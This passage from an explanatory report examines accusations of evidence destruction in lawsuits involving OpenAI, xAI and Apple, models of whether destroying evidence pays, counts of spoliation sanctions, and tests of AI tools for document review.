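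X objected to the order, arguing that Musk "is not a plaintiff in this action" and that nobody was refusing to cooperate, as MLex's *X Corp. defends objection to producing Musk messages in US antitrust suit* (2026) reported. Its lawyers said OpenAI should subpoena Tesla and SpaceX. That is a reasonable argument about legally separate companies, but it was weakened because Musk had not kept their business separate. xAI's finance chief had sent the company's financial updates to Musk's SpaceX address. In early June, District Judge Mark Pittman upheld Ray's order, finding "reason to believe" that Musk might be conducting X or xAI business on the other accounts. 9to5Mac's *Court orders Elon Musk to turn over Tesla and SpaceX emails* noted that Pittman did not set a deadline.

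OpenAI had itself used a similar argument in New York, where *The New York Times* and other news organisations are suing it for copyright infringement. When the *Times* asked for direct messages that OpenAI's employees had sent on X, the company said it did not control them, because California law bars employers from demanding access to employees' social media accounts. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this argument. The law stops employers from demanding passwords, but Wang concluded, as quoted by SDNY Blog, that nothing in it prevents OpenAI from collecting messages sent "for work purposes". Wang reasoned that California companies could otherwise hide such messages permanently by sending them from supposedly personal accounts.

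These rulings concern where a party must search. Neither judge found that a company had moved its business to other accounts to hide it. But a search limited to a developer's own systems would have missed both Musk's SpaceX email and the messages on X. It can be a sign of such a gap when a chief executive seems to have written surprisingly few emails.

### OpenAI's deleted datasets and chat logs

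Authors suing OpenAI over the use of their books have tried to learn why it deleted two training datasets in 2022, before they sued. The datasets contained books from Library Genesis, an online collection of pirated works. OpenAI first said that it had stopped using them, but later claimed that its reasons for deleting them were privileged. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce internal messages about the deletion, including messages with its in-house lawyers, ruling that it could not offer an innocent explanation and then withhold the evidence that would test it. OpenAI said it would challenge the order before the district judge, so the order may not be final.

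That ruling was about privilege, and it did not establish that OpenAI had deleted the datasets to keep them from the authors or that it had a duty to preserve them in 2022. The messages could help answer both questions. If they show that lawyers discussed the risk of a copyright suit before the deletion, the duty may have begun earlier than OpenAI's opponents could otherwise prove. The messages would help OpenAI if they show that engineers were simply clearing out files they no longer needed.

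The news organisations' dispute is about ChatGPT's conversations with users, which may show how often it reproduced the organisations' articles. On 13 May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had asked it to erase. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, Wang thought it too early to weigh whether this was proportionate, and wanted the logs kept until the court knew more. The order prevented further losses but did not find that OpenAI had done anything wrong.

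OpenAI and the news organisations later agreed to end the general preservation duty, in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). From 26 September 2025, OpenAI could again delete most conversations on its usual schedule. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), it still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and continue saving outputs from agreed accounts.

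In July 2026 the news organisations asked for sanctions. They alleged that OpenAI had deleted ChatGPT logs and had hidden for two years that it had tools for finding their content in its training data and in ChatGPT's outputs (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (World IP Review, *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*). Neither the allegations nor the denial is a court finding.

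The legal consequences depend largely on when OpenAI deleted the logs. If it did so before May 2025, the judge would have to decide whether it should have kept them without a court order once the *Times* had sued in 2023. If it deleted logs that Wang's order covered, it would also have disobeyed a court, which is usually easier to prove than an intent to deprive an opponent of evidence. The agreement might have allowed OpenAI to delete logs after September 2025.

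The accusation about search tools is different because the evidence still exists. Suppose a newspaper wants to know how often its articles appear in a training dataset. If engineers would have to build new software to find out, the developer can argue that the search would cost too much for what it is likely to reveal. That argument is much weaker if the developer already has a program that does this. A developer that hid such a program could therefore lead a judge to overestimate the cost of the search. The other side could use its own AI to search the data, but only if the judge first gave it access. The news organisations would still have to show that the tools did what they claim and that OpenAI had a duty to disclose them.

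### Brockman's journal and an unprepared witness

Wang did make a finding against OpenAI in March 2026. An opponent in a lawsuit may list topics and require a company to send a witness prepared to answer for it. Wang found that OpenAI's witness "was not sufficiently or properly prepared" and that the pattern of objections and the answers that followed had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reproduced these parts of the order.

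This finding concerns obstruction of a deposition, with no suggestion that anyone deleted anything. Obstruction is easier to remedy than deletion, because a judge can order the company to send a better-prepared witness. But preparation matters a lot when messages about a decision have disappeared, because a witness who has not asked the relevant colleagues cannot say who made the decision or why.

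In the same order, Wang told OpenAI to produce the journal of Greg Brockman, its president and co-founder. The journal had first come to light in *Musk v. Altman*. Company deletion policies rarely affect a private journal, because its author decides how long to keep it. A journal may also be more candid than a memo written for colleagues. The order to produce it does not mean that OpenAI had improperly hidden it, since a company can reasonably object that most of an executive's diary has nothing to do with a copyright claim.

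Wang also ordered OpenAI to hand over two collections of ChatGPT logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, once the parties had agreed how to remove information that identified users. There are too many logs for lawyers to read, so the news organisations will need software to search them, and the results will depend partly on which conversations OpenAI kept.

### Apple's accusation

Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, claiming that it had stolen trade secrets through former Apple employees. The suit centres on Chang Liu, an engineer who left Apple for OpenAI in January 2026 and kept using a MacBook owned by Apple. At the time, OpenAI was asking another judge to make xAI pay $1 million in legal fees over a trade-secrets case that had twice failed, according to *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026).

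OpenAI eventually returned the laptop. In a brief filed on 31 August, Apple alleged that the laptop contained evidence that Liu "sent instructions for destroying evidence" to a colleague at OpenAI and that the colleague agreed to follow them. Apple's lawyers also wrote that "evidence is being destroyed", implying that the destruction was continuing. Claims Journal's *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs* (2026) reported the filing and OpenAI's response.

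OpenAI called the dispute "a mess of Apple's own making" and blamed Apple's "sloppy procedures" for departing employees. It said Liu had opened Apple's files to help former colleagues with work for Apple, and that the files were irrelevant to his job at OpenAI. It published extracts from text messages to support this. As Claims Journal reported them, these replies address why Liu looked at the files but do not explain the alleged instructions to destroy evidence.

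The instructions would be important if they match Apple's description, because people rarely put plans to destroy evidence in writing. Apple would still have to establish when Liu sent them, what he wanted destroyed and whether the colleague did it. It would also need to connect the instructions to OpenAI. Google's general counsel set its chat default for the whole company, whereas Apple has accused one engineer of writing to one colleague. A judge might hold OpenAI responsible if managers knew, or if the company was slow to issue a litigation hold, but the laptop alone may not contain evidence of either.

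The judge was due to hear arguments on 1 October about Apple's request to bar OpenAI from using the alleged secrets. Granting the request would not be a finding that OpenAI had destroyed evidence.

### Why the accusations cluster on two companies

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta's AI unit have not faced comparably prominent accusations of destroying evidence about AI models. The findings about Google's chats came from cases about apps, search and advertising, and the rulings on Meta's lawyers concerned research on teenagers. Microsoft is OpenAI's co-defendant in the *Times* lawsuit, but Wang's March findings about the witness and the journal concerned OpenAI.

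This is only weak evidence that the other developers keep better records, because a developer that nobody has sued could have the same habits as xAI without any court hearing of them. OpenAI and xAI are fighting several large lawsuits, including against each other, and litigants often accuse their opponents of hiding things. X told the Texas court in April 2026 that OpenAI had "persistently evaded" its requests for documents, according to Law360's *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*. Ray remarked that the case was already "replete with countless discovery disputes" when it was less than five months old.

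Settlements also leave accusations undecided. By September 2026 Apple had settled with Musk's company, by then called SpaceXAI, but the claims against OpenAI continued. Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reported that the court would not let OpenAI read the settlement because it was not relevant to the remaining case. If OpenAI settled too, a judge might never rule on whether the former finance chief's account was true.

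### What opponents obtained anyway

Much candid evidence has still come out, including Brockman's journal. Court records also revealed text messages between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about a possible joint bid for OpenAI (Rogelberg, 2026, *2 years after Musk challenged Zuckerberg to a cage match*). The emails from xAI's finance chief to Musk's SpaceX account survived too, and helped persuade two judges to order a wider search. Apple also recovered its laptop. These examples suggest that AI developers can't easily keep their private communications out of court.

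They also show how hard it is to control every copy. A text message is normally stored on two phones, whose users may work for different companies with different lawyers. An executive who sets Signal messages to auto-delete may later discuss the same subject by email. A former employee cannot recover a deleted message, but can testify that the company used auto-delete and describe what people discussed.

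These examples do not show, however, that little has been lost, because they may be no more representative than Google's surviving chats. If the former finance chief's account is correct, the ten emails that X and xAI had produced by May could come from the less sensitive part of Musk's correspondence. The Zuckerberg texts do not rule this out.

The people who obtained this evidence also had unusual advantages. OpenAI could pay two law firms to pursue xAI's messages, and its witness had recently been xAI's finance chief. Musk had the money for a long lawsuit, which revealed the journal, and the news organisations could then ask for it by name. Even wealthy litigants cannot always use evidence from one case in another. In December 2025 X, Apple and OpenAI agreed that the Texas judge would hear any dispute about using the Texas documents in a California lawsuit. A small regulator or a reporter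 would have had neither a former finance chief as a witness nor the power to demand Musk's email, and AI would not have provided either.

### What a rival cannot ask for

These lawsuits are all commercial disputes over competition, copyright, trade secrets and control of a company. None is about whether a developer hid evidence that a model was dangerous or misaligned (pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Discovery covers only relevant documents, so the subjects of these disputes limit what the parties can demand.

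The Texas judges applied that limit several times. In the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026) of 22 January, Ray refused xAI access to OpenAI's source code because it was irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok, and because xAI had not first tried to get the information it needed from less sensitive material. The court also declined to add Jan Leike as a custodian. Leike had led OpenAI's alignment work, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, before leaving for Anthropic in 2024. The court noted Leike's "lack of involvement" in the Apple project and found that the files had minimal relevance, if any.

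Both decisions seem right for an antitrust case about iPhones. xAI also competes with OpenAI and has commercial reasons to want its code and its researchers' correspondence. But the decisions kept the files of the person who had been responsible for alignment at OpenAI out of the case, even though the parties spent months demanding documents from each other.

Ray explained in May that an opponent who wants to add a custodian to those a company has chosen must show that the person probably has "unique relevant evidence not already produced". On that basis Ray added Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, who had probably been a key decision-maker, but refused to add Tim Cook, then its chief executive. The rule saves the cost of searching every senior employee's files, but it is harder to satisfy when the person is a safety researcher whom outsiders have never heard of and whose work the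 company has not described.

The part of the Texas case closest to AI safety was a dispute about Apple's own staff. X and xAI pointed out that Apple had called ChatGPT "the safest generative AI chatbot" while limiting its employees' use of it, and they wanted all documents about Apple's internal rules on such products. Ray thought the limits did not necessarily contradict the statement, since Apple might have considered ChatGPT the safest chatbot available and still wanted precautions. Apple had to produce the rules but not the discussions behind them. The rules were enough for the antitrust claim, but employees would have written down any specific worry about the product in the discussions.

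In a lawsuit by someone whom a model had injured, or an investigation by an agency with authority over AI safety, the researchers' test results and warnings to managers would be central. The court's reason for leaving out Leike's files would no longer apply, and a developer with something to hide would have a much stronger motive to make sure those files contained little.

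## Economic models and sanction counts: does destroying evidence pay?

A company that thinks of destroying a damaging record has to weigh what the record could cost it in court against the penalty if somebody finds out. Let L be the liability at stake, a the chance of losing the case if the record survives, and b the chance of losing without it. Let p be the chance that an opponent detects the destruction and a court punishes it, and S the cost of that punishment. For a company that cares only about money, destruction pays when

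(a − b) × L > p × S

Suppose an AI developer faces a $1 billion claim, and an internal test report would raise its chance of losing from 40% to 60%. Destroying the report saves the developer $200 million on average. If the chance of punishment is 50%, the sanction must exceed $400 million to deter the destruction. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true values in a real case.

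Fines for lost or withheld evidence have been far smaller. In 2004 Judge Gladys Kessler fined Philip Morris $2.7 million for deleting emails and barred the supervisors responsible from testifying, according to ProPublica's *How Corporate Lawyers Made It Harder to Punish Companies*. In 2008 the chipmaker Qualcomm had to pay $8.7 million over its handling of electronic evidence. In the example, a fine of that size would deter the developer only if the report changed its chance of losing by less than half a percentage point. Fines have not obviously grown along with companies and claims. eDiscovery Today's *The 2025 Discovery Case Law Year in Review from Minerva26* (2026) mentions "seven-figure sanctions" for poor supervision of discovery.

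An adverse inference can cost much more than a fine because it raises the chance of losing the whole case. To deter the developer, it would have to raise that chance from 40% to more than 80%. An instruction that only restored the 60% chance the developer would have faced had it kept the report would not be enough. The developer would escape detection half the time and face a 40% chance of losing, so its average chance would be 50%, still lower than if it had kept the report. Any remedy that only repairs the harm has this weakness unless detection is certain, and a federal judge can order nothing stronger without a finding of intent. Even a default judgment, which makes losing certain, would add only $600 million to the developer's expected loss, so it would deter destruction only if the chance of detection were above one in three.

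The formula leaves out several reasons not to destroy evidence. Executives who destroy it risk prosecution, and they may care more about prison than about the company's savings. A judge who learns of the destruction may distrust the company's witnesses on everything else. The lost record might also have helped the company in another case. On the other hand, one damaging report can lead to many lawsuits, which makes L larger than the claim in any one of them.

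AI could both increase and reduce the incentive to destroy the report. If lawyers would probably have overlooked the report among millions of files, a was low and the developer had little reason to destroy it. Software that reliably finds the report raises a. If a rises from 60% to 70%, the sanction needed for deterrence rises from $400 million to $600 million. If the sanction stays at $400 million, the chance of punishment has to rise from 50% to 75%. AI might provide some of that increase by spotting gaps in the record. It might also raise b by piecing the story together from other documents, which would make destroying the report less useful.

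### Reading a missing record

If a company is known to hold a record but refuses to show it, others can infer that the record is damaging, so an opponent does not always have to prove that the company destroyed something. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers how strong this inference can be.

In a simple model, each of many developers has one safety test score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely. A developer can publish its score or keep quiet, but it cannot fake one. If everybody kept quiet, readers would assume the average, 0.5, so developers with higher scores would do better to publish. Readers would then know that the silent developers had scored below 0.5 and would assume 0.25. Those above 0.25 would publish too, and so on down the scale. Eventually every developer except the worst publishes, and readers treat silence as the worst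 possible score.

The reasoning depends on everyone knowing that the record exists. In 1985 the accounting theorist Ronald Dye worked out what happens when it may not. Say that a developer has no record with probability t and cannot prove that it has none. The silent developers now include some with nothing to show and some with a bad score to hide. The first group has an average quality of 0.5. If developers hide every score below a cutoff c, the second group averages c/2. A developer exactly at the cutoff gains nothing by publishing, so c must equal the average quality of all the silent developers:

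c = [t × ½ + (1 − t) × c × c/2] ÷ [t + (1 − t) × c]

The solution is c = √t / (1 + √t), where t is the share of developers with no record and c is the share of scores, starting from the worst, that the other developers hide. They hide the worst sixth of scores if 4% of developers have no record, and the worst third if 25% have none.

Routine deletion raises t, which makes silence more common and harder to interpret. When t is 4%, a fifth of developers are silent, and four in five of those are hiding a bad score. When t is 25%, half are silent, and only half of those are hiding a bad score. More developers hide bad scores in the second case, but a reader who accuses a silent developer of doing so is much more likely to be wrong.

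Deletion can hurt a developer in this model too, because one that has lost an excellent score looks no better than one that is hiding a poor score. Readers' average estimate across all developers stays at 0.5, so any gain for developers with bad records is a loss for those with good ones. The model treats missing records as bad luck, whereas companies choose their deletion timers. A reader who knows that a company kept a 24-hour timer running after it expected a lawsuit has good reason to hold that choice against it.

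Courts are less free than the readers in the model to hold silence against a company. A plaintiff must prove its case, and the intent requirement restricts what a federal judge may tell jurors about lost electronic evidence. If jurors have no other evidence, a silent company may therefore do better in court than it would with a well-informed outsider. Legislators and journalists are free to suspect the company, but they may never learn whether they were right unless they can compel documents or testimony.

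### Heavier penalties and better concealment

Sanchirico (2006) argued in *Detection Avoidance* that raising the sanction, S, deters destruction less well than it appears to, because offenders can spend money on lowering p, the chance of detection. Reducing that chance by one percentage point is worth $1,000 to an offender who faces a $100,000 fine, and $2,000 to one who faces a $200,000 fine. A heavier fine therefore persuades some people not to offend but gives the rest more reason to hide what they did.

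In 1990 the economist Arun Malik pointed out that penalising an offence gives the offender a reason to conceal it. Sanchirico, a law professor, applied this point to cover-ups. Penalising the destruction of evidence gives a company a reason to conceal the destruction, and penalising the concealment gives it a reason to conceal that as well.

In Sanchirico's example, the original cover-up and its concealment each carry a $400,000 fine. Spending $1,000 more on concealment cuts an offender's chance of being fined for the original cover-up by two percentage points, but adds one point to the chance of being fined for the concealment. Expected fines fall by $8,000 for the cover-up and rise by $4,000 for the concealment, a net gain to the offender of $4,000 before the $1,000 cost. If legislators raise both fines to $1 million, those amounts become $20,000 and $10,000, so the net gain before cost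 rises to $10,000 and the higher fines encourage the extra concealment.

Legislators could in theory solve this by punishing each further layer of concealment more severely than the last. But investigators can hardly tell a cover-up from the cover-up of a cover-up, and offenders would have a strong incentive to blur the difference. The federal sentencing guidelines that Sanchirico examined punished further layers less. They implied about eighteen months in prison for obstructing justice, six more for obstructing the investigation of that obstruction, and nothing extra for any layer after that.

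Sanchirico qualified this argument by pointing out that if a penalty stops a company from destroying evidence, there is no destruction to conceal, so the total amount of concealment may rise or fall. The argument is still a good reason to doubt that heavier penalties will always help, but Sanchirico did not measure how often they backfire.

In other models, too, the result depends on the circumstances. In a model by Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013), a higher fine can lead price-fixing cartels to overcharge customers more, because they put more effort into avoiding detection. This happens only where the authorities run a leniency programme. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* considers offenders who have several ways to avoid detection, some of which the state cannot punish. Deterring the punishable ways does not necessarily reduce overall avoidance or deter the original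 offence.

Never creating evidence is one of the methods that the state usually cannot punish. If a technology firm's staff fear penalties for deleted chats, they may talk in person instead, and Rule 37(e) does not cover unrecorded conversations. Sanchirico quoted a manual in which the railway company Union Pacific told its accident investigators that "no useful purpose is served by extensively documenting evidence".

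Without records, though, people forget what they agreed, repeat work and break promises they meant to keep. Jennings (2024) argued that some long-running illegal activity in organisations also depends on records, so companies can hinder it by discouraging those records and detect it by retaining the ones people make anyway. An AI developer would find it particularly hard to do without test records, because its engineers need the results to improve the next model.

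Destroying records also used to be expensive. To save money, Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, dismissed some of its shredding staff in 2000. By June 2001 its Houston accountants were surrounded by papers that the firm's policy required them to destroy. Rambus, a chip company, allegedly held an annual "shred day" with burlap sacks and, at least once, pizza, beer and champagne. A default timer deletes messages for almost nothing and doesn't rely on employees to do it. Sanchirico's estimate that concealment is costly therefore fits paper files better than modern chat.

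Andersen's later history shows that the size of fines can understate the risk of destroying evidence. The firm shredded Enron documents in bulk after learning of a government inquiry, and a jury convicted it of obstruction in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later because of faulty jury instructions, but by then the firm had collapsed. When a company's clients depend on its honesty, losing their trust can hurt it more than any penalty a judge would impose.

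Sanchirico wanted investigators and courts to make concealment less effective rather than rely mainly on heavier penalties. If employees secretly keep copies to trade for leniency with prosecutors, a company gains less by shredding its own. Unlike a new penalty, this approach does not give anyone another offence to hide. A chat archive that employees cannot switch off would work similarly, since an executive who wanted to avoid a record would have to communicate outside the company's system. Sanchirico would keep sanctions but rely on them less for cover-ups than for crimes such as theft.

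*Evidence Tampering* (Sanchirico, 2004) offers an explanation for why the law concentrates on destruction shortly before or during a lawsuit. Years earlier, a manufacturer can seldom predict which documents a future opponent will use, so it gains little by destroying any particular one. As a trial approaches, it becomes clear which documents matter, and penalties are needed more. This explanation is convincing when someone chooses which papers to shred, but less so when a timer deletes everything, because the company does not have to predict anything. It will lose helpful messages along with harmful ones, but it may accept that loss if it expects to be sued far more often than it sues.

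### The cost of keeping too much

Severe penalties also affect companies with nothing to hide. Suppose a company has a 1% chance in each lawsuit of losing messages by accident and having a judge mistake this for deliberate destruction. If the sanction is $400 million, the expected cost is $4 million per lawsuit. The company would sensibly spend up to that amount on storing and reviewing extra messages, even if almost none mattered.

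Companies said they were preserving more data than they needed to. Microsoft's in-house lawyers wrote in a 2011 letter that the "burden of over-preservation grows heavier by the day", and the letter became a rallying cry for the campaign to change Rule 37(e). ProPublica reported that corporate defence lawyers and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce campaigned for the change for five years. The rule's drafters accepted the argument about cost, but the companies had an interest in making it, and their complaints do not show how much of the expense came from fear of sanctions.

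More neutral evidence comes from *Motions for Sanctions Based Upon Spoliation of Evidence in Civil Cases* (Lee, 2011), written by a researcher at the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. Lee found that sanctions were rare but did not consider the fear of them irrational. A small chance of a severe penalty can change a company's behaviour. Lee also cited an earlier finding that each type of dispute over electronic evidence raised a party's litigation costs by about 10%.

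The intent requirement reduces this fear for careless companies, but it also protects some guilty ones. Allman described a 2023 ruling in which a judge found no intent because it was "just as likely" that someone had approved a deletion through inattention. Such a case lowers p in the formula even though the opponent detected the loss.

### Motions and sanctions before and after 2015

Lee made the most careful count from before the rule change. It covered 131,992 civil cases filed in 19 federal districts in 2007 and 2008, excluding cases brought by prisoners or people without lawyers and cases transferred for joint handling. Lee searched the dockets and found a motion about lost or destroyed evidence in 209 cases, or 0.15%. In 153 of these, a party asked for sanctions. Judges ruled on 95 of the requests and granted 27.

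Disputes over electronic evidence then became more common. The law firm Gibson Dunn counted federal cases in which a party sought sanctions for lost electronic evidence and found 89 in 2009, 100 in 2010 and 150 in 2011, according to Logikcull, a company that sells software for handling such evidence. Logikcull itself surveyed rulings made after the rule changed in December 2015. It also helped ProPublica review about 900 federal civil cases over six years in which electronic evidence had disappeared.

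| Count | What it covers | Period | Share of motions granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | 95 rulings, all kinds of evidence | Cases filed 2007–2008 | 28% |
| Lee | 58 rulings, electronic evidence | Cases filed 2007–2008 | 34% |
| Logikcull | 237 rulings under the new Rule 37(e) | 2016–2018 | Under 40%, in full or in part |
| ProPublica | Severe measures, such as adverse inferences | 2014 and 2019 | 51%, then 19% |
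| ProPublica | Lesser penalties, mostly fines | 2014 and 2019 | 76%, then 38% |

Lee's 34% and Logikcull's figure come from counts that used different methods, so comparing them doesn't show that little had changed. Lee used dockets, which record even the motions that a judge rejects in one line. Lee also discussed an earlier study of published opinions, which found that judges had granted 57% of 401 motions for sanctions over electronic evidence. Part of the gap between 34% and 57% is probably because judges are more likely to write an opinion when they impose a sanction.

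ProPublica's comparison is more informative because ProPublica applied one method to both years. The fall from 51% to 19% is large, but its uncertainty is hard to judge because ProPublica did not say how many motions judges decided in each year. Logikcull's figures for the most severe sanctions are similar. Its *How rule revisions and growing expertise are “de-risking” eDiscovery* reports that judges denied 82% of motions for those sanctions in whole or in part in 2018.

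A fall in successful motions does not by itself show that the new rule caused it, but one case comes close to a direct test. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, sued CKB168, an alleged pyramid scheme. In 2015 Judge Roanne Mann found that the company's failure to preserve data "far exceeded mere negligence" and decided that jurors should assume the data was unfavourable. Two months later, on the same facts, she withdrew the penalty because the conduct did not meet the new rule's standard. Five defendants later pleaded guilty to criminal charges or lost at trial.

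Courts have still been able to impose severe sanctions. Allman described a case against the headset maker Plantronics, in which an executive had deleted an unknown number of emails and urged others to do the same. The judge told jurors they could presume the emails would have helped GN Netcom, the company suing Plantronics. GN Netcom still lost at trial, although an appeals court later reversed because the judge had excluded expert testimony. Even when a judge allows this adverse inference, the party that destroyed evidence can have a good chance of winning.

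These rates give a rough idea of how the new rule affected deterrence. If opponents detected and challenged half of all deliberate destruction, and judges punished it at the 2014 rate, p would be about 26%. Deterring the developer that would save $200 million by destroying its test report would then take a sanction of more than roughly $780 million. At the 2019 rate, p would be under 10%, and the sanction would have to exceed $2.1 billion, more than twice the original claim. Deterrence clearly weakened, but these figures exaggerate the problem, because many unsuccessful motions concern accidents, and judges presumably punish deliberate destruction more often than the average.

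### The destruction that nobody counts

All these counts start with a motion, so they omit every case in which the opponent never noticed the destruction. If 1,000 companies destroy evidence and opponents catch 100 of them, even a perfect count of court disputes will include at most 100. If twice as many companies destroy evidence but each is half as likely to be caught, the count will stay the same. A fall in sanctions could mean that companies are preserving more, that judges are applying a stricter test, or that companies are hiding the destruction better.

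Cases often end before an opponent has had time to discover that evidence was lost. In Lee's sample, the first sign of a dispute over lost evidence appeared on average 513 days after filing, about twice as long as an ordinary civil case lasted. The cases with such disputes were also unusually contentious, with about 16.5% ending at trial, compared with 0.6% of civil cases in general. Judges never acted on 30% of the sanctions motions, often because the parties settled first. Some parties filed their motions very shortly before settling, which suggests that the threat of a sanction helped them bargain, an effect that counts of imposed sanctions also leave out.

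The rule change may also have altered which motions lawyers file. Some plaintiffs' lawyers told ProPublica that they no longer bother to file them. If they dropped mainly their weaker motions, the remaining ones should have succeeded more often, so the fall in the success rate would understate how much stricter judges became.

Sanchirico found that the best-known survey figure on destruction of evidence was worthless. Several law review articles reported that half of all litigators considered it a frequent or regular problem, and credited a survey that the Harvard professor Charles Nesson had never conducted. The figure came, through two rounds of citation, from an unpublished 1983 report by Steven Pepe, who had asked lawyers about "unfair or inadequate disclosures". A lawyer who merely wished that an opponent had revealed more could have answered yes. Sanchirico concluded that almost everybody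 in the field believed tampering was common, though nobody had reliable data to confirm it.

The best chance to measure hidden losses of evidence comes when a company stops deleting and somebody can compare its records from before and after, as the plaintiffs in the advertising technology case did with Google's chats. They could do this only because Google had switched off an auto-delete timer that its opponents had already discovered.

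## Experiments on what AI reviewers find and how access limits them

AI's effect on the incentive to destroy evidence depends on how well it finds relevant documents and detects missing ones. Researchers have studied AI's ability to find documents in some detail, but they have done much less work on its ability to detect missing ones, most of it outside the legal field.

### Finding relevant documents

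Suppose a collection holds 1,000 documents, 100 of them relevant to a case, and a program flags 150, of which 80 are relevant. Its recall (the share of the relevant documents it found) is 80%. Its precision (the share of the flagged documents that are relevant) is 53%. Either figure can mislead on its own, since a program that flagged everything would have perfect recall but only 10% precision. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low. Lawyers also measure elusion, the share of the discarded documents that are relevant. Here it is 20 out of 850, or about 2%, even though the program missed a fifth of the relevant documents.

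Lawyers used machines for this work long before generative AI. In 2009 tests on 569,034 emails, precision ranged from 67% (with 87% recall) to 88% (with 69% recall), according to *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026).

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison on 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid industry records. The standard of relevance was demanding. A document counted only if it showed compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard for US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. One review used aiR, a generative AI tool made by the software company Relativity. The other used a team of 24 people, with older software that learned from their decisions which documents to show them next. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the AI's decisions and marked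 73 as relevant. One of the lawyers who ran the test, Keeling, in *Results Are In*, reported these results on Relativity's website:

| | AI tool | Human team with older software |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% (64 of the 73) | 64% (47 of the 73) |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Lawyers' time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

Cormack and Grossman, who had helped develop older methods of this kind, reanalysed the data and objected that the two reviews involved different tasks. In the human review, a document counted as relevant only if the software selected it and a contract lawyer then agreed. Nobody checked the AI's selections this way. The contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so better software could hardly have raised that review's recall. When Cormack and Grossman gave the same lawyers the final say over the AI's selections, the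 AI's recall fell to 59.5%.

Without the lawyers' filter, the older software had a recall of 97%, but it selected 34,409 documents, about three quarters of the collection. Another older method, which Cormack and Grossman trained on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions, was more practical. It roughly matched the AI tool and ran in eight seconds on ordinary hardware, after less than an hour of preparation. Cormack and Grossman could not compare costs because Relativity declined to disclose its charges. The saving in lawyers' time is impressive, but the test does not show that generative AI finds evidence that older tools cannot.

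Some of the apparent errors are disagreements about what is relevant. If two lawyers each mark 100 documents as relevant and 50 are the same, their overlap is 50 out of 150, or 33%. The expert's selections had a 32% overlap with the contract lawyers' and a 42% overlap with the AI tool's on its stricter setting. In earlier studies, the overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 16% to 35%. When one expert judged the same documents twice, the two sets of decisions overlapped by only 60% to 81%.

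The expert in the Redgrave test later reviewed again 151 documents that only the AI had flagged, this time with the AI's reasons, and changed ten of them to relevant. Cameron pointed out in *Gen AI TAR* that the original reading had therefore missed at least ten of 83 relevant documents. No second expert checked the changes, so the first may have corrected real mistakes or merely been persuaded by the AI's reasons.

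Price may matter more than accuracy to a small regulator or a newsroom. ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-document responsiveness test, model price did not predict accuracy* described a June 2026 test of nine models by DecoverAI, a company that sells review software. DeepSeek V4 Pro found 22 of the 27 relevant documents with 81.5% precision and cost $0.0027 per document. Claude Opus 4.8 cost thirty times as much and had a lower F1 score. One run on 100 documents is far too little to rank the models, but it does show how much their prices differ. Reading a million documents would cost about $2,700 with DeepSeek and $81,300 with Claude.

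### Who runs the search

A company normally searches its own files, so its opponent cannot measure the recall of the search it depends on. The human team in the Redgrave test used the standard check, sampling the documents it had set aside, and calculated a recall of 100%. The expert randomly sampled the whole collection and put it at 64%. According to Cameron, the standard check could not detect relevant documents that a reviewer had wrongly rejected, and these rejections also trained the software to look for the wrong things. A company could therefore certify a search in good faith even though it had missed a third of the evidence.

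Its opponent may not be entitled to the figures that would reveal this. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn Corp.*, a federal court in California ruled in June 2026 that LinkedIn could let aiR make the final decisions about relevance. LinkedIn had to disclose this and the fact that people were checking samples, but not its elusion estimates, its error rate or the number of people checking. *Generative AI Does Not Eliminate Discovery Burden* (Robey-Phillips and Solinger, 2026) called the ruling a resounding win for the defence. That January, Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) had found no authority that declared this use of generative AI reasonable.

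The court also let LinkedIn narrow the files with search terms before the AI read them. This was a reasonable way to limit the cost, since just two of the 19 custodians had about 800 gigabytes of data. But it removes one of the main advantages of a language model, its potential to recognise a subject nobody has named. Freshfields' *The AI Blind Spot* (2026) cited an indictment in which prosecutors treated "surgery" and "flights" as code words for inside information about company deals. A search for "merger" would discard those messages before any AI could read them, though the law firm doubted that AI would always recognise such codes.

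### Classifying privileged documents

Software has helped lawyers find privileged documents for years. *An Empirical Study of the Application of Machine Learning and Keyword Terms* (2019) described a case in which a predictive model found more than 100 privileged documents that a carefully checked list of keywords had missed. *An Empirical Study on Transfer Learning for Privilege Review* (Zhao, Ye and Yang, 2021) tested BERT, an early language model, on three sets of real documents. BERT did better than logistic regression, a simpler statistical method that was then the industry standard. Models trained on one set also did reasonably well on another from the same or a similar field, so a firm might not have to train a model from scratch for each case.

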